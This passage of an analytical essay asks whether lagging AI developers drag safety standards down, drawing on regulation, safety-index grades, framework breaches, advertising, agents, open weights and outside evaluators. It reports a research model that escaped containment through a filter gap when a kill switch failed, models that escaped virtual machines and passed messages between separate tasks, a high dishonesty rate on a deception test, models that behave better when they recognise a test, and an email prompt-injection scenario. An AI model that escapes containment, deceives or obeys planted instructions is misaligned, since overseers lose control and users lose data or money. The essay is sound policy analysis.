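The EU AI Act goes further, because its main duties do not depend on what a company has promised. Anyone who supplies a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" in the EU must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is a tenth of California's, and the Act sets no minimum revenue, so it covers more of the lagging companies. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum is $300 million.

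The code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed it. Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Act applies whether or not a company signs, so Meta still has to reduce serious risks and must show in some other way that it has done so.

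Companies that follow the code set their own limit on acceptable risk and promise not to go ahead with a model that exceeds it, which leaves some room for a low standard. But the Commission can now demand information, test a model and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. This makes the Act the closest of these rules to a public minimum standard, although how high that standard is will depend on what the Commission enforces. The Act would also be hard to enforce against a foreign developer that has no European business and lets anyone download its models.

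The United States has chosen voluntary commitments at the federal level. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. On 3 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

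The six include Meta and SpaceX, whose models have trailed the leaders', so the accord covers at least some lagging firms. It does not cover Chinese developers, the competitors Amodei's argument is mainly about. The accord is voluntary, as was the vaccine makers' 2020 pledge, but the FDA could refuse to license a rushed vaccine, and no American agency has that power over AI models.

In a November essay, Amodei calls on Congress to require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators at every frontier company, and to let the government block a model's release or even its training. He also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Unlike Anthropic's own 14-day wait, the proposed waiting period would also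 apply to competitors, so a company would not have to give up part of its lead to comply.

Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Lifland also supports giving the government power to block models, but expects its decisions to be disputed, because nobody can yet measure these risks well enough to settle the disputes.

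## What AI companies have done: market position and safety practice

If the lagging-firm claim holds for AI, developers that are behind should have weaker safety practices than the leaders, and a shortage of money should help explain why.

### Capability, money and safety grades

The broadest comparison of AI companies' safety practices is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index's summer edition grades nine companies from A+ to F. The table below covers seven of them. The other two, China's Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, received a D−.

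The research group Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 on its capability index in November 2026 and found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with it. The testing company Artificial Analysis, which uses a different scale, gave Fable 5.2 a 65 and Meta's Muse Wonder a 44. SpaceXAI was formerly called xAI, and the index still uses the old name.

| Company | Capability | Main source of money | Main constraint | Grade and score |
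|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Leading (174, Epoch) | Sales to businesses and developers | Cost of computing power, with no older business to pay for it | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Leading (about 174, Epoch) | Subscriptions, business sales and some advertising | The same, plus a very large number of free users | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | In the leading group | Google's advertising | Little financial pressure | C (2.01) |
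| Meta | Behind (44 to Anthropic's 65, Artificial Analysis) | Advertising on its social networks | Heavy spending on AI that it has yet to justify | D+ (1.32) |
| SpaceXAI | Behind | SpaceX's other businesses and investors | Small income from AI compared with its costs | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | Behind (outside the top ten in April) | A Chinese hedge fund | US limits on advanced chips | F (0.47) |
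| Mistral | Behind | Business customers and investors | Far less money and computing power than the leaders | F (0.33) |

The constraints are judgements about each business, not measurements. The scores use the American grade-point scale, on which a C+ is worth 2.3. OpenAI's grade is a C+ in the index's text but a C in its table, and the C fits its score of 2.28 better.

The three most capable companies have the three highest grades, as the claim predicts. If capability and grades were unrelated, the chance of this would be 1 in 35.

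The grades match the companies' finances much less closely. Anthropic and OpenAI have no profitable older business, yet they score higher than Google and much higher than Meta and SpaceXAI, which have other businesses to support their AI work. A company whose whole value is its chance of winning has the most reason to hurry, according to the arithmetic based on Gan's formula. Anthropic and OpenAI come closest to that description, so the grades give the constraint link little support.

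### Why the grades can't show cause

The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, from public documents, news reports, safety tests and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, including risk assessment and governance. The experts judged companies against fixed standards rather than against each other, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. Each company's overall score is the average of its six area scores.

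The index partly measures how much a company discloses. Information sharing is one of its six areas, and one indicator in that area is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Leaving that area out doesn't change the order of the seven companies in the table. But the reviewers also relied on companies' disclosures when assessing the other areas, and the institute acknowledges that it can't always tell poor transparency from poor practice.

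Five of the nine companies answered the survey, and those five have the highest scores. If answering were unrelated to score, the chance of this would be one in 126. Answering may have raised their scores, or companies with better practices may have had more to report.

The current harms area depends more on how models behave in tests, although it also covers incidents and military work. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which both trail the leaders, got a C− there, just below the C for OpenAI and Google and well above Meta's D−. Lagging firms therefore look less uniformly bad when reviewers can examine products as well as documents.

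Even a perfect measure would not establish the cause of any link between market position and safety practice. A company with more money can hire more safety researchers. A reputation for safety may also attract talented staff, who then help the company take the lead. Nationality matters too, because Chinese companies tend to follow government standards and publish fewer voluntary commitments. Seven companies are too few to separate these explanations statistically.

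Changes over time are slightly more informative, because they compare a company with itself. Between the winter and summer editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, with more testing and a fuller safety framework, although it was still behind on capability. xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Its safety grade fell after it gained a rich parent company by joining SpaceX in February 2026, which is the opposite of what the constraint link predicts.

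xAI's fall may partly reflect changes to the index. The institute had added indicators for serious incidents and military work, and reviewers criticised xAI because people had used its chatbot, Grok, to create sexual images of others, including minors. xAI also failed to answer the survey for the first time.

### Companies accused of breaking their own rules

xAI provides the clearest example of a lagging firm taking a risk that its own rules ruled out. The framework that xAI (2025) published on 20 August allowed it to deploy a system only if the system's dishonesty rate on a test called MASK was below one in two. MASK first establishes what a model treats as true by asking a neutral question, and then puts the model under pressure to lie. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model contradicts its own belief.

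Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent for a new coding model. xAI wrote that the result did "not currently pose serious concerns" because it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. The company also considered the model less able than its flagship, Grok 4, to help with weapons or cyberattacks.

Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported that xAI's release of a coding model violated its safety policy. The forum post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* noted that xAI had not directly acknowledged a violation. The passage that set the limit made no exception for coding models. Such an exception would be hard to justify, because a coding agent acts on a user's computer, where a false report about what it has done could cause real damage.

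xAI (2025) kept the same limit in its next framework. But the framework that xAI (2026) adopted on 30 June no longer mentions MASK or any numerical limit in its section on loss of control. xAI had a motive to release the model because it was trying to break into a market for coding tools that its competitors already dominated, but whether that was its reason is unknown.

Leading companies have faced similar accusations. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having a "High" capability for cyberattacks. OpenAI wrote in the model's safety report that it lacked definitive evidence that the model reached that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the classification required OpenAI to add safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI hadn't done so.

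OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The company said its tests and internal experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't do this, and that it was "confident in our compliance".

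OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure this kind of independence. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought the framework's wording was clear. California's attorney general would not say whether the state was investigating.

OpenAI was not a lagging firm overall, but Nolan describes the model as part of an effort to regain the lead in AI coding. Because OpenAI was trying to catch up in coding, its case supports the risk-taking link better than its overall rank suggests. It still doesn't support the constraint link, because OpenAI could have survived a delay of a few weeks.

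In July, critics argued that another OpenAI model, which the company was using internally, had reached the higher "Critical" level. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed this and whether it would add the required safeguards before continuing (Fortune, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026).

The accusation against Google concerns Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3. Gallagher presents the Midas Project's case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. After an update on 12 February 2026, Deep Think scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. Google's framework requires new safety evaluations when an update brings meaningful new capabilities.

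A Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that further evaluations by Google had confirmed the update's safety. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out seven days after the update, with a separate safety report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along, which is plausible but unproven.

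Of the three cases, xAI's is the easiest to judge because the company had committed to a specific number. OpenAI and Google had vaguer rules and could argue about what they meant. DeepSeek and Mistral had published no safety framework that they could be accused of breaking, so a count of known breaches would make them look the most careful.

### Advertising in chatbots

Whether leaders match lagging firms depends on which firms acted first. Advertising is a useful case because it gives companies a financial reason to use private conversations.

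Microsoft showed ads in its Bing chatbot in 2023. It was far behind Google in search, but it was one of the world's richest companies and hardly needed the money. Perplexity, a much smaller company that sells an AI search engine, followed in November 2024. It said it needed the money because subscriptions alone would not bring in enough to share revenue with publishers, though it had reason to give the public a sympathetic explanation.

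OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising a "last resort" in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI began showing ads to people using ChatGPT free or on its cheapest paid plan. *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026) quotes the company's promise that advertisers would see only totals, such as the number of clicks, and not a user's chats. But OpenAI would choose ads using a person's past chats as well as the current conversation, which goes beyond search advertising based only on what someone has just typed.

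OpenAI says ads help pay for free access. By 31 August, its advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, so that was less than a dollar a year per user. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced ads with pictures and more ways for advertisers to measure results.

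Smaller or weaker firms did run ads before OpenAI, as matching requires, but OpenAI's own costs are a better explanation for its decision. ChatGPT had far more users than Perplexity, so OpenAI had little to fear from a rival that earned some money from ads. Microsoft's and Perplexity's experience may have made running ads look less risky, much as Facebook's conduct gave Google cover. The market leader can also be the firm under a business constraint, as OpenAI was when it led in users but had no older business to pay for them.

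OpenAI's closest rivals did not immediately follow it in putting ads in their chatbots. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that Google had no plans for ads in its Gemini app, though Google already showed them beside AI-written answers in its search engine. In February, Anthropic promised to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of ads. Neither position cost much at the time, because Google had revenue from search and Anthropic earned most of its money from companies.

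### Agents with access to email and money

A personal agent can read someone's email, browse the web and buy things for them. Combining these abilities is risky. For example, a stranger could send an email with hidden instructions, and an agent that obeyed them might forward private messages or spend the user's money.

OpenAI, the company with the most users, was among the first to offer such an agent. Its ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, could connect to a user's email and shop online, but it asked for permission before important steps such as a purchase.

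OpenClaw, a free agent by the independent developer Peter Steinberger, then went further by running on people's own computers and letting them give it broad access to their accounts. It became popular in early 2026, and OpenAI hired Steinberger that February to work on personal agents. The hire suggests that OpenAI wanted to follow his success. But OpenClaw was not a struggling company, so a business constraint doesn't explain the risks it took.

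Meta and OpenAI launched more ambitious agents at about the same time. On 21 October, Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's Muse agent in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). Meta must therefore have launched it around early September. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, that month for customers on expensive plans. The agents can act without waiting for a request, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects.

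Companies take months to develop products like these, so it is unlikely that either one copied the other's September launch. On 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots to customers paying $20 a month, which Fortune described in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) as part of its competition with Meta. OpenAI may well have been matching Meta on price and availability. Showing that Meta lowered OpenAI's safety standard would require evidence that OpenAI dropped a protection, such as asking before a purchase, because Meta's agent lacked it. Even if OpenAI dropped no protections, a wider release exposes more people to whatever risks the agents have.

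### Models that anyone can download

Most developers keep their best models on their own computers. Others publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run and modify it. This is a cheap way for a lagging firm to win users, but those users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous.

DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 seems to have influenced OpenAI's approach to open models. Altman said later that month that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about them. In August, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, its first open language models in more than five years. The order of events and Altman's remark make this the best example of a leading AI company adopting a riskier practice from a lagging one.

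OpenAI matched DeepSeek by releasing open models, but it kept its own limit on how dangerous they could be. Before the release, it trained a version of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and found that even this version stayed below its "High" level. It also kept its strongest models closed.

Leading firms can also influence lagging ones. When Meta published the weights of its coding model CWM later in 2025, it compared the model's dangerous abilities with those of existing open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Meta concluded that CWM was unlikely to add much risk beyond what those models already posed. In this marginal-risk argument, OpenAI's release was part of the baseline that made Meta's seem acceptable.

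Commercial competition has led rich companies to publish model weights too. In December 2026, Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model and presented it as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Amazon was following Chinese developers, although it was not desperate.

There is little sign that open models have weakened the safeguards on leading companies' strongest models. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in 2026 and could write programs to exploit them. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos even though many less capable models were freely available.

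The marginal-risk argument would have been weak in that case because no open model could do the same, but it becomes stronger as open models catch up. A better test of matching will be whether Anthropic and OpenAI keep a safeguard once anyone can download a model with the ability it protects against.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI twice paused some of its work in 2026 while competitors carried on. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models.

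TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the second pause to an internal research model that escaped a restricted training environment. The model had found a gap in a filter meant to keep it off the internet, and OpenAI's kill switch failed.

OpenAI then moved this training to an environment without live internet access and used its strongest models to search for ways out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says the models found ways to escape virtual machines (simulated computers meant to contain them), reach the internet, and communicate between tasks that should have been separate. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says a central system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

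The second pause lasted 11 days and probably did little to weaken OpenAI's position. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index had been rising by about 14 points a year, or less than half a point every 11 days. Even at twice that pace, OpenAI would have lost less than one point, and it was roughly level with Anthropic again in November. This estimate is only rough, because the pause affected future models and other research continued.

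OpenAI also had reasons to pause that were unrelated to ethics or rivals. A model that escapes during training can damage the company's own systems, and another incident could have led to lawsuits or new laws. The pauses therefore show that a leader will accept a short delay after it has had an accident, but they are weaker evidence that it would accept a long delay to prevent harm that might never occur.

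### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

The best example of an AI company matching a higher standard is OpenAI's pledge to admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic had already committed to embedded evaluators when Altman made the pledge on 12 September 2026, promising them the same access as employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the pledge as a response to Anthropic.

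In October, Anthropic gave six people from the evaluator METR access much like that of its own staff. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, each with a narrower scope.

| Organisation | What it will examine at OpenAI | Known terms |
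|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Bad behaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, and how well its monitoring works | Sets its own priorities within the access OpenAI allows |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests detect deception and manipulation | On site for six weeks |
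| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research stresses its right to explain publicly the limits it worked under. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Transluce also sets out the conditions for its staff in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

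Many safety researchers thought this fell far short of Altman's promise of employee-level access, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agrees, but considers the four organisations credible and the work valuable. He thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than independent assessment.

OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. The accord came more than two weeks after the pledge, so it can't explain why Altman made it, but it may explain why OpenAI carried out a version of it. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise within days but only partly matched its practice. Companies can also partly match a lower standard, as OpenAI did when it published weaker models than the ones it kept closed.

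### Competition for safer models

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026) that competition has made models safer. He says the pressure to release new models has given companies a strong incentive to build better tools for alignment, the work of making models behave as intended.

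Rinehart's main example is Petri, an automated auditor. One AI model holds realistic conversations with another and tries to get it to deceive, flatter or sabotage, and a third model scores the result. Companies can run such tests repeatedly and train their models to do better. Over 2025, the scores of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI improved substantially, but Rinehart calls xAI "a different story altogether".

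The improvement shows that standards can rise while companies compete, but not that competition caused the rise. Researchers might have built the same tools without competition. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test than it would in ordinary use, as xAI warns in its frameworks. The OpenAI incidents of 2026 happened after the period Rinehart describes, so good scores in 2025 did not guarantee safe behaviour from more capable models.

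Still, Rinehart's comparison bears directly on whether leaders match a laggard's lower standards. If they had matched xAI's, their scores should have worsened too. Their scores improved, perhaps because businesses don't want to buy an AI model that lies to them. That incentive is strongest for faults that customers notice, as in Tsoy's model of travel agencies, and much weaker for rare disasters that would mostly harm other people.

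Customers may also have rewarded restraint in a dispute over military work. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, while critics said its agreement left room for surveillance of Americans.

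OpenAI was a leading company when it took a competitor's business, and it did not need that business to survive. Leading companies had also been the first to relax their rules on military work. OpenAI dropped its general ban in January 2024, and Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025, both before xAI won its first large Pentagon contract in July 2025.

Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store download chart within days of the dispute. This is as if a company in the camera example gained customers by refusing to sell recordings, which would reduce the money it lost by refusing. But free downloads bring in little money, and Anthropic depends mainly on business customers, some of whom also work for the Pentagon and might have had to stop using Claude. The publicity may have brought in many of the new users, regardless of what they thought of the company's principles.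 Anthropic still kept its two restrictions and gave up the contract.
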